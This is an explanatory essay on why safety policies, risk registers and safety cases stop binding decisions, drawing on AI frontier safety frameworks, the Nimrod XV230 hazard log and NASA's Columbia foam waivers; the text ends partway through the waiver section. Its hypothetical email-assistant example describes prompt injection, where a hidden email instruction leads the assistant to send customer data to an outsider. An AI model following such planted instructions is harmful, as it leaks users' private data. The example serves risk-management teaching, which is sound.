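# Why safety policies and risk registers become paperwork, and what makes them bind decisions in AI organisations

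## What safety policies and risk registers are meant to do, and how they lose their effect

A safety policy is a written statement of what an organisation will and will not do to keep risk at an acceptable level. Airlines, hospitals, banks and armed forces have long had such policies, and since 2023 companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have begun to publish their own. Organisations also keep related documents, such as lists of known risks, arguments that a product is safe enough to sell, and records of who agreed to an exception. These documents are meant to ensure that the people who decide whether to launch a product, fly an aircraft or run a test take account of dangers that others have noticed, but those people often do not. Sociologists since the 1970s, and later safety researchers, have described how an organisation can keep its documents complete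 and signed while its managers decide much as they would have without them.

### What each document is for

*Safety management systems* (2023), an introduction by HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, says a safety policy should establish senior management's commitment and set out responsibilities. The system HSSIB describes also includes risk management, which finds and reduces hazards, assurance, which measures whether the controls still work, and promotion, which covers training and communication.

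A risk register is the working list that supports a safety policy. Each entry names a risk and gives its likelihood, severity, controls, owner and next review date. Engineers call it a hazard log. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that registers are common in many industries and that companies sometimes keep them to meet a regulator's requirements. A register can meet those requirements even if engineers never use it.

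A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It applies only to that use. For example, a safety case for a chatbot that answers questions about train times does not cover the same chatbot once it can issue refunds.

Controls rarely remove a risk altogether, and someone has to accept or refuse the residual risk that remains. A waiver records an organisation's decision to go ahead without meeting a safety requirement. A useful waiver names the requirement, the reason for the exception, the person who made the decision and the date the permission expires.

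AI developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The central commitment is to apply certain safeguards, or to halt, once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests show that ability, the developer adds stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

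METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards on deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development, so a frontier safety framework may not include a promise to stop. There is also little outside control over the promises that do exist. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model, and only limited outside assessment of whether developers comply with their own frameworks.

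### When a policy binds

None of these documents stops anything by itself. A policy binds when it changes a decision that would have gone differently because of schedule, cost or competition. Suppose a team has promised a customer a new feature by 1 June, and a test on 25 May shows a safety fault. The policy has bound the team if it requires a fix and the launch moves to 20 June, but not if the team launches on 1 June and records the fault to fix later, however firm the policy's wording.

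It is often hard to tell whether a policy affects decisions. If executives sign every waiver, the policy has no force, because each waiver lets the launch go ahead on schedule. The policy has some force if they refuse some waivers, or grant them for thirty days on condition that the problem is fixed. A halted launch is weak evidence that the policy binds if the product was not ready anyway. A policy can also bind without any visible event, because engineers may not propose a design they know reviewers will reject.

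It is hard to test whether a safety document binds decisions, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The evidence has to be indirect, such as a date that moved, a design that changed, money or computing power that went to a different team, or a request that a reviewer turned down over the objections of whoever was responsible for revenue. Most of these outcomes depend on stop authority, the recognised power of a person or body to halt a release, a training run or a test, or to require a redesign. A policy that binds can still be bad, since it may stop the wrong thing.

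### One register entry over six months

A hypothetical company sells an AI assistant that reads incoming office email and drafts replies. One known danger is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in an email, such as to forward the last ten invoices to an unfamiliar address, and the model follows it. In January, the company's risk register contains the following entry.

| Field | Entry |
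|---|---|
| Risk | A hidden instruction in an incoming email makes the assistant send private customer data to an outsider |
| Likelihood | 2 out of 5 (between 1% and 10% a year) |
| Severity | 3 out of 5 |
| Score | 2 x 3 = 6, out of a possible 25 |
| Controls | A filter scans every incoming email for hidden instructions; an employee approves every reply before it goes out |
| Owner | Head of product security |
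| Review date | 1 July |
| Status | Mitigated |

In January the entry is accurate. If attackers send 200 such emails a year, the filter stops 99% of them and lets two through. The employees who approve the replies catch 95% of what gets past the filter, so the company should expect 0.1 leaks a year, or one every ten years. The head of product security has accepted this residual risk.

In February the company replaces the model with a more capable one. The new model is better at following long and indirect instructions, including hostile ones, and attackers find wordings that the old filter misses, so the filter now stops 90% of attacks. In April the sales team asks for faster replies, and the company allows the assistant to send routine replies, 60% of the total, without approval. In May the assistant gains access to customers' shared files, so one leak can expose far more than one mailbox.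 In June the head of product security changes jobs, and the reminder about the July review goes to an account that nobody reads.

Of the 200 hostile emails, 20 now get past the filter. If they are spread like the rest of the mail, 12 of them lead to replies that go out with no human check. Employees review the other eight and miss 5% of them, or 0.4 on average. The company should now expect about 12 leaks a year, more than a hundred times the January figure, and each leak can do more damage. Rescoring the risk would give 5 for likelihood and 4 for severity, for a score of 20, but the register still lists it as a 6 and "Mitigated".

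The engineers accurately described the new model in their release notes, and the sales team accurately described the new feature in its plan, but nothing connected either record to the entry in the register. An executive who checks the register in July before approving the next version will find a low score and an owner, and will probably approve it, whereas a blank entry might have prompted a question. Real logs have fallen behind in a similar way. Engineers had left hazards open in the log for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft before a fire destroyed one of the aircraft in 2006.

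The company could cancel the score whenever the model, the filter or the approval step changes, and have its release software block the product until a named owner has scored the risk again. The April feature would then have stalled until the sales team redesigned it, waited for a better filter, or obtained a waiver with an executive's name and an expiry date on it. But a company that changes its product every week would have to rescore dozens of risks every week, and tired reviewers would soon be signing without reading. Someone would also have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new score, and schedule pressure could influence that decision.

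### What the score leaves out

A score can mislead even when the owner keeps it up to date. Many registers rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The user picks a band from 1 to 5 for each and multiplies the two numbers.

A 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss (probability multiplied by cost) of $1 million. On a typical risk register scale, the chance falls in the lowest band and the cost in the highest, so the score is 1 x 5 = 5. A 30% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $30,000 but scores 4 x 2 = 8. A manager who works down the register from the highest score will deal with the $100,000 risk first, although the expected loss from the billion-dollar risk is 33 times as large. If anything, expected loss understates the difference, because a company can absorb many losses of $100,000 but might not survive one of $1 billion.

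Multiplying likelihood and severity ranks as if they were quantities distorts the comparison between risks. Each step up a scale usually stands for a multiple of the one before. If every step on both scales means a tenfold increase, the expected loss depends on the sum of the two ranks. Risks with ranks of 1 and 5, 3 and 3, and 5 and 1 then all have the same expected loss, because each pair adds up to 6, but their products are 5, 9 and 5. Multiplication therefore scores rare catastrophes, which frontier safety frameworks exist to prevent, below mid-grid risks with the same expected loss. The top severity band also has no ceiling, so losses of $1 billion and $100 billion both get a 5.

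*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, shows that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Where the severe risks are also the rare ones, a matrix can produce decisions worse than random choice. Cox advised using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgments behind each rating.

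The matrix is still useful because experts often have no probabilities to multiply, and a coarse grid at least gets a group to discuss the same list. For a new AI risk, nobody may know whether the chance is 0.1% or 3%. Bengio and colleagues observe that frontier safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Even so, an owner who can choose between a 1 and a 2 must have some range in mind, and writing that range beside the score takes little effort.

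A wrong score can also change who makes the decision. In NVIDIA's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, engineering teams document the evaluation results for models with the two lowest risk scores. A score of 4 requires a detailed assessment and the approval of a business unit leader, and a 5 requires the approval of an independent committee. This sensibly saves senior attention for serious matters, but it also gives a team with a deadline a reason to argue for a 3, which needs neither approval.

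### Why the documents and the work come apart

The email company drifted into its position by accident, but several writers have argued that such drift is too common to be accidental. They disagree about the cause.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the oldest of these explanations in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because governments, funders and professions regard them as signs of a properly run body, whether or not the structures help with the work. When the formal rules eventually get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps the rules for outsiders to see, while staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It gives managers good reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between the rules and the work. On this account, the email company has a register because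 large customers ask to see one before they sign a contract, and nobody expected the sales team to read it.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, for evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and for civil defence after a nuclear war. The planners had almost no experience of success to draw on. Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" and argued that their main effect was to reassure the public and the regulator that somebody was managing the danger. A fantasy document would fail even if everyone followed it, unlike a decoupled policy, which may be a good policy that nobody follows. AI developers run this risk whenever they write down a response to an event that has not yet happened, and the only protection is to test the response beforehand.

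Michael Power, a professor of accounting, traced the problem to auditors. *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997) describe how the demand for accountability spread auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors need something to check, so organisations turn their work into auditable records, and in time producing those records becomes a goal in itself. In Meyer and Rowan's account, the paperwork does not affect the real work, but Power argued that it does, because staff move their effort towards whatever produces a record. The July entry at the email company would pass many audits because it has an owner, a score, two controls and a review date.

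Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, the record of a session held by an Australian workplace safety regulator, asked its audience what evidence inspectors rely on when they regulate management systems in the hope of indirectly affecting frontline work. HSSIB's *Culture follows structure* offers a standard for the answer, which is that assurance should check whether controls are working "honestly, not to produce comfort".

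The question in Comcare's title draws on *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019), which distinguishes two things that most organisations treat as one. Safety work is any activity whose main purpose is managing safety, such as meetings, forms, training and audits. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Serious injuries are too rare in most workplaces to show whether a given activity prevents them, so organisations rely on evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan conclude that safety work is primarily a performance and only in part a means to an end. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because a safety manager can work sincerely for years with no way of telling whether the work has prevented any injuries.

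Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, followed safety professionals at work. The professionals spent their time on administrative work, demonstrating safety to others and the social side of the role, and found it hard to get physical changes made in their organisations. They often could not state a task's objective. When their advice conflicted with line management's aims, those aims took priority. This affects whether a policy binds, because the people who knew the policy best lacked the power to enforce it. An ethnography describes a few settings closely and cannot show how common the pattern is.

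The framework divides safety work into four kinds: social, demonstrated, administrative and physical. *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post hostile to the paper, objects that this division reflects the paper's assumptions about what safety is, and argues that safety is really about helping people to tackle risk and engaging with them ethically in their work. The objection gives some reason not to treat the four categories as complete, but it does not address the observation that organisations count activities because they cannot count injuries that did not happen.

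A safety document can also do harm. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, point out that some safety documents remove an organisational block on starting work, such as a contract clause that forbids work until a plan exists. Once somebody has written the plan, work can start even though the hazard is still there. The document then does change a decision, but in favour of going ahead. The paper is theoretical, so it shows one way this can happen but not how often it does.

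The last explanation is quantity. Rae and others (2018), quoted in *Decluttering Safety* by Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), gave the name "safety clutter" to paperwork, jobs and routines that pile up "in the name of safety" without making the work safer. Each item may have made sense when somebody introduced it. Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people from the Australian construction industry, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials. One contractor described a company that tracked its vehicles in real time but still made drivers fill in the old journey management form. An employers' representative said that written method statements had grown to between 60 and 90 pages and everyone knew nobody read them, so companies had added a short risk card but kept the long document. Another contractor was dealing with four or five external auditors within twelve months, each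 with a different view of what the safety system should contain.

These are opinions, and the people who gave them have their own reasons to dislike paperwork. Lim and colleagues say that nobody has tested what happens when a company removes the supposed clutter, and they warn that some of it may protect people. It is also unclear why so few organisations fix a system that their own staff describe this way. Hald, Gillespie and Reader (2025) argue in *Problems in dealing with problems* that researchers have explained how an organisation's culture causes failures much better than how it stops people from correcting them. They draw on existing theory to propose a model of "corrective culture" to fill this gap.

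Each explanation calls for a different repair. If the email company's register is decoupled, somebody needs the power to delay a launch because of a risk recorded in it. If the filter never worked against a determined attacker, the company needs to test it by attacking its own product, and giving the register's owner more authority will not help. If the auditors are the problem, they should test the filter instead of checking that the entry names an owner. If the problem is that the entry is one of 900, the best repair might be to delete 800 of them, but this is difficult because nobody knows for certain which ones to delete.

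### What audits correct and what checklists change

There is less evidence on this than the confident tone of the literature suggests. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) complain in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that their field has little high-quality research that tests interventions. Two bodies of work do come close to addressing the question.

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae classified the corrective actions from company safety audits by what each would change. Most would change documents and administrative arrangements, for example by completing a form or revising a procedure, and few would change physical hazards in the workplace. Power's account predicts this result, and the corrective actions are stronger evidence than interviews because they are what the auditors asked for in writing. However, the study did not measure injuries, so it would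 not detect whether a better procedure might have made a site safer some months later.

The other concerns the surgical safety checklist, a very simple safety document. The World Health Organization drew up 19 items for the operating team to confirm aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it at one hospital in each of eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

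Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical safety checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 of the province's hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported almost complete compliance.

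The Ontario staff may have ticked the boxes without holding the conversations. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial accompanying the study that the checklist had probably failed because teams had not really used it. The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered, and local leaders introduced the checklist and trained the staff. In Ontario, the instruction came from above, together with a duty to report. If Leape is right, the same checklist saved lives in one setting and became paperwork in another, and nobody could see the difference from the compliance figures.

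The two studies do not prove this. The 2009 study had no control group, and its teams knew that researchers were watching, so part of the fall in deaths may have come from other improvements or from being observed. Ontario's hospitals also started from a much lower death rate, which left less room for improvement. The Ontario result is still compatible with a real benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The Ontario figures do rule out a halving of deaths like the one the 2009 study reported. They also show that near-perfect reported compliance is poor evidence that a safety measure is working.

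### The case for paperwork

Organisations still need documents to preserve the reasons for their decisions. When the head of product security left the email company, all that remained of her knowledge of why an employee had to approve every reply was what the register recorded. Without that entry, her successor would have seen only a slow and slightly irritating step in the product. AI companies need this kind of memory more than most, because their staff move often and their models change every few months.

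Documents also let people who never meet coordinate their work. The sales team that asked for automatic replies could only have known that the approval step was a safety control if somebody had written it down where the team would look. A conversation is enough in a company of twenty people, but not in one of several thousand, where separate teams train the model, build the filter and sell the product.

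HSSIB attributes transformative reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail to safety management that was built into organisations' formal structure and required by regulators. The claim is hard to assess because those industries also acquired better engines, reactors and signals over the same decades, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of safety management from that of the new technology. But it does count against the view that formal systems are merely for show. HSSIB's explanation also relies on regulators, which the frontier safety frameworks mostly lacked when companies first published them.

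Rae and Provan, whose paper critics of safety bureaucracy usually cite, argue that organisations may need safety work even where it prevents no injuries. Without it, organisations could not convince stakeholders that they were doing enough, and those stakeholders would stop them from pursuing their business. Outsiders can therefore ask for more than a document in return for the approval a company needs, even if the argument can sound like an excuse for safety work done only for show.

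What people can hold a company to depends on how its policy is worded. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to take safety seriously. But if the company promises to withhold a model until a named safeguard has passed a named test, an employee, a journalist or a court can compare the promise with what the company did. A mismatch can have legal consequences, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

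## The Nimrod aircraft's hazard log

From September 2002, British military regulations required safety cases for military aircraft, so that engineers would find potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. By 2005, the Royal Air Force (RAF) had a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. The manufacturer, a project team in the Ministry of Defence and an outside adviser had worked on it. The safety case's hazard log listed a hot air duct that ran close to fuel, and the project team had graded that risk "Tolerable". On 2 September 2006, fuel ignited on the duct aboard the Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

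In December 2007 the Defence Secretary appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is the main public account of how the log came to be wrong. Hugh Pennington, a bacteriologist who wrote about the Review in *Normalisation of Deviance*, noted that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some staff from the ministry. But Pennington thought the conclusions left no doubt about the Review's independence. Haddon-Cave significantly criticised ten people, including two successive heads of defence logistics.

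### Fuel beside a hot pipe

XV230 entered service in October 1969, and over the next twenty years design changes brought fuel and heat together. According to the Review's executive summary, Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct for hot engine air in about 1969. British Aerospace connected a supplementary cooling system to it in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. The ducting passed through a compartment beside a fuel tank. Haddon-Cave said the pipes were at 400 degrees. The compartment had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it in flight.

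Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, define a zonal hazard as an unsafe interaction between two systems caused by their positions relative to each other. One engineer can check the fuel system and another the air system without either finding a fault, so somebody also has to check the compartment as a whole.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the crew's last radio contact five minutes after the first warning. The presence of enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the RAF's Board of Inquiry had to rely on photographs and recording equipment. It concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during refuelling, or leaked from a coupling or pipe, and had ignited on the duct. Haddon-Cave was certain that the duct had ignited the fuel. He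 thought the fuel had most likely come from an overflow during refuelling, with a leaking coupling the next most likely source.

### How hazard H73 became "Tolerable"

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005. Haddon-Cave put its cost at several hundred thousand pounds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry.

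By the end of its two phases, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the entry for the fire risk from the duct, which BAE had not properly assessed. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work.

A log with 40% of its hazards open can still be useful, since the customer can see from it how much work remains. The Nimrod log could have been useful in this way if BAE had pointed out the gaps when it handed over the work. But at meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified.

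The project team and QinetiQ could have found out by reading BAE's reports. The project team gave the job to a relatively junior person, did not supervise that person adequately, and did not read the reports carefully. It also did not follow its own safety management plan or appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the work properly. QinetiQ sent somebody who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, then signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave later said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

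Three organisations had therefore approved the safety case, but the project team and QinetiQ were relying on what BAE had told them, so their signatures added almost no evidence that the aircraft was safe. The signatures did make the document look more reliable to anyone who saw it afterwards.

The project team still had to deal with the hazards BAE had left unresolved. It graded H73 "Tolerable", on what Haddon-Cave called an inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis. The whole entry depended on one judgement of likelihood. George Baber, who led the team, later said that the possibility of an explosion in the compartment had been graded "improbable", the trade website Army Technology reported.

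There were good reasons to question it. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to treat them as normal. In November 2004, after BAE's work but before the safety case was complete, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". If people had been using the log, they would have linked the rupture to H73 and reassessed the hazard, much as the email company should have reopened its entry when the model changed.

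In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturers. This simplifies his own findings, because the ministry's team chose the final grade for H73. Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough if the same team had been just as inattentive.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk, that somebody would have dealt with it, and that XV230 would not have been lost. His first claim is hard to dispute, because the hazard already had a number in the log. The second is less certain, because commanders fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq might have resisted any limit on refuelling. But practical measures existed. After the accident, the RAF stopped refuelling the Nimrod MR2 in the air and introduced a stricter inspection regime, according to the Ministry of Defence's response to the Review.

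### Why nobody looked harder

The people who worked on the safety case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption had fatally undermined the work. The record was reasonable evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it looked, because 30 years without a catastrophe cannot show that a rare catastrophe will not happen, and because the aircraft and its use had changed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, operations had become more intense since the late 1990s, and the parts were ageing.

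The assumption also changed what the engineers looked for. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the task was to show from historical documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than to look for gaps in its safety. Haddon-Cave called this kind of work archaeology. An old design document can show what the designers intended, but an engineer has to inspect the aircraft to find out whether a coupling now leaks.

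The ministry had treated the safety case as a document to buy. Haddon-Cave's criticisms of military safety cases in general included audits that checked the process but not whether the content was right, and long reports that helped consultants justify their invoices. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, called the aim of producing a document "the biggest bear-trap". A customer needs a convincing argument and somebody with the skill to challenge it.

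The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base in Scotland, were best placed to challenge the Nimrod safety case. According to Haddon-Cave's speech, none of them helped draw it up, and very few knew it existed. They might not have spotted the danger from the duct, since crews had flown with it for decades. But they knew how the aircraft behaved during refuelling and how often it leaked, and the safety case depended on both.

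Meanwhile, it had become harder to tell who was responsible for airworthiness. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the ministry's reorganisations, describes how the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, gave up full airworthiness audits and lost its Inspectorate of Flight Safety. The ministry also removed a senior level from the chain through which it delegated responsibility for airworthiness. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the level above him was removed, and that his superiors had at times failed to supervise him.

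Most of these changes followed the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, which aimed to modernise the armed forces and save money. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported equipment in service, had to cut its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 people had to be on top of their budgets to get ahead, whereas before they had to be on top of airworthiness. Unlike the savings target, an open entry in the hazard log had no figure or deadline unless somebody chose to give it one.

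A team that reviewed the Nimrod fleet in 1998 had warned about this conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Delays to the replacement aircraft then kept the old ones flying longer. Haddon-Cave wrote that without those delays, XV230 would probably no longer have been in service in September 2006.

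Haddon-Cave called these pressures a significant causal factor. They explain the project team's conduct better than anyone else's. Baber and a colleague were preoccupied with savings and reorganisation, which Haddon-Cave thought partly explained their failures but did not excuse them. But the ministry's savings target did not require BAE to mislead its customer or stop QinetiQ's staff from reading a report before they approved it. Haddon-Cave accepted that reform of defence procurement was long overdue, so he was not arguing against every cut.

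The ministry could have learned of the problem from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began to report in 2001, the year BAE began work on the Nimrod safety case. The inquiry heard that safety cases were becoming bureaucratic and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. An assistant chief inspector of railways told it that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

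### What the companies said

BAE first responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident would "never finally be determined" (reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). This is partly fair about the fuel, because Haddon-Cave could only rank its possible sources by likelihood, but it is a much weaker defence of the safety case. H73 concerned the duct, which the Board of Inquiry and Haddon-Cave both identified as the source of ignition. BAE would have failed to assess that hazard properly even if XV230 had never caught fire.

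BAE went further the next day. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), it acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal processes between 2001 and 2004, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. It did not admit deliberate concealment, which was the most serious part of Haddon-Cave's criticism. In its first statement, QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it.

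The ministry also apologised. Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's widely reported remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and blamed structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. This is compatible with his harsher description of the safety case as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism" if people can care about safety in general while approving a particular document they have not read.

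### The Military Aviation Authority

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. But he recommended that the ministry rename them "Risk Cases", bring the work in-house and give crews and maintainers a major role in it. Each type of aircraft would have one short risk case, backed by a single risk register, for as long as it stayed in service. He also endorsed advice from Kelly and another York academic, John McDermid, that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe. If a safety case argues that the risks are under control, its readers expect to see which risks remain and what somebody is doing about them.

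These changes would have improved the document, but the project team would still have decided whether the fleet's risks were tolerable, which conflicted with its job of delivering savings and keeping the ageing aircraft available for operations. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended that an independent authority take control of the whole airworthiness regime. Seven weeks after the Review appeared, Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth told the House of Commons how the government would carry out the recommendations, including the creation of a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009).

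The Military Aviation Authority, which began work in 2010, writes the regulations for military flying and audits the units and companies that have to follow them. It is independent of the teams that buy and support aircraft and of the commands that fly them, but it remains part of the Ministry of Defence. Its officials can reject a weak safety case without missing a savings target of their own. However, the ministry pays the authority's staff and still has to balance its budget, and this funding can affect the authority's independence as much as its reporting lines do.

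The regulations also make a particular person responsible for each risk to life. Jones and Wilson explain that Regulatory Article 1210 requires a "Duty Holder" to identify and assess the risks to life on the aircraft they are responsible for. The Duty Holder must demonstrate that each risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, the latter broadly means that the expense and effort of reducing the risk further would far outweigh the benefit. Under a rule like this, leaving a hazard open and unclassified is a failure to comply, and a particular person has to answer for it.

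But the project team had also called H73 "Tolerable". The regulation improves on the old arrangement only if somebody examines the demonstration and is willing to reject it. Personal responsibility gives Duty Holders a strong reason to examine it critically before signing. It could also encourage them to collect more paperwork to protect themselves, the habit Haddon-Cave wanted to end.

Not all of Haddon-Cave's ideas survived in the form he gave them. The ministry's manual on the subject, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the name "safety case", though it does distinguish the safety case from the report that summarises it and covers safety cases that last throughout an aircraft's life. It also teaches engineers to set out the argument in a structured form. Haddon-Cave had warned about one such method, Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out an argument as a diagram. He had seen diagrams that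 were yards long and worried that their complexity gave people false comfort.

There is little evidence on whether the authority has made flying safer. In *Piper 25*, a speech published by Judiciary UK, Haddon-Cave said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, and that the authority was well on the way to becoming a "world-class organization" in a remarkably short time. He had proposed the authority himself, and it was still new when he spoke. His remarks are better evidence that the ministry acted quickly than that engineers now find hazards they would once have missed. The Nimrod could not provide a direct test either, because the RAF retired the MR2 in 2010, just as the authority was starting work.

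## NASA after Columbia and the US Navy's submarine safety programme

Three years before the Nimrod fire, NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia to a hazard that its engineers had known about since 1981. During the launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The wing failed when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

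The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) gives the fullest account of how NASA came to accept the foam hazard. It concludes that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and it compares NASA with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for preventing submarine losses. Both NASA and the Navy had written requirements, hazard analyses and certificates to sign. But NASA's shuttle programme could waive its own requirements and paid for the safety staff who checked it, while the Navy had given those powers to separate offices.

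### How foam became an accepted risk

NASA's specification for the shuttle allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from small losses due to normal heating. Parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle to fly if they had expected this. But Columbia and later flights landed safely. Foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures.

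NASA had two standard labels for a known problem. An "accepted risk" was a threat that staff understood, could not completely remove and considered unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant that staff understood the threat and that it posed no danger to the crew or the vehicle. Foam loss did not fit the first definition because it kept happening, and nobody had done the analysis needed to justify the second. In 1992, after the external tank shed a piece of foam measuring about 26 by 10 inches, one NASA office closed the matter as an accepted risk and another as not a safety issue. The next launch could go ahead under either label, so NASA did not have to resolve the disagreement.

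That piece came from the bipod ramp, an area of thick foam near the front of the tank. On an earlier flight, in October 2002, a chunk of the ramp had come off and damaged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", a status that required a named organisation to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had given that status to every earlier ramp loss they knew about, but this time the shuttle programme refused. The next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, but the programme gave the tank project until 5 December to report on the cause, and later extended the deadline past Columbia's flight. A long launch delay would have kept the International Space Station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit and delayed a new station module. The investigators thought this schedule had influenced the decision.

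At the readiness review on 31 October, the tank project's manager argued that the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong, and that foam loss was no more or less likely than before. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the foam would stay on. Its calculation left out three earlier losses, included the right-hand ramp, where nobody had ever seen foam come off, and treated flights without pictures as flights without losses. After the accident, the investigators counted seven losses in 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. Some of the seven came to light only after the accident, but even the four that NASA knew about in 2002 implied a rate several times higher than 1%. Raising the risk per flight from 1% to 10% raises the chance of at least one loss in ten flights from about 10% to about 65%.

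The managers at the review eventually agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new label acknowledged some danger, but the managers changed nothing on the tank, and nobody updated the hazard report on debris. NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis when engineers changed a design, but not when something went wrong in flight. The Nimrod team missed a similar prompt to revise its analysis when a duct ruptured on another aircraft in 2004.

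### Three thousand waivers

The shuttle's Critical Items List included 4,222 entries for failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 (77%) of them. It granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, so many waivers reflected the shuttle's basic design rather than carelessness. More than 36% of the waivers, at least 1,160, had gone ten years without a review. Reviewing every waiver once every two years would have required about six reviews each working day.

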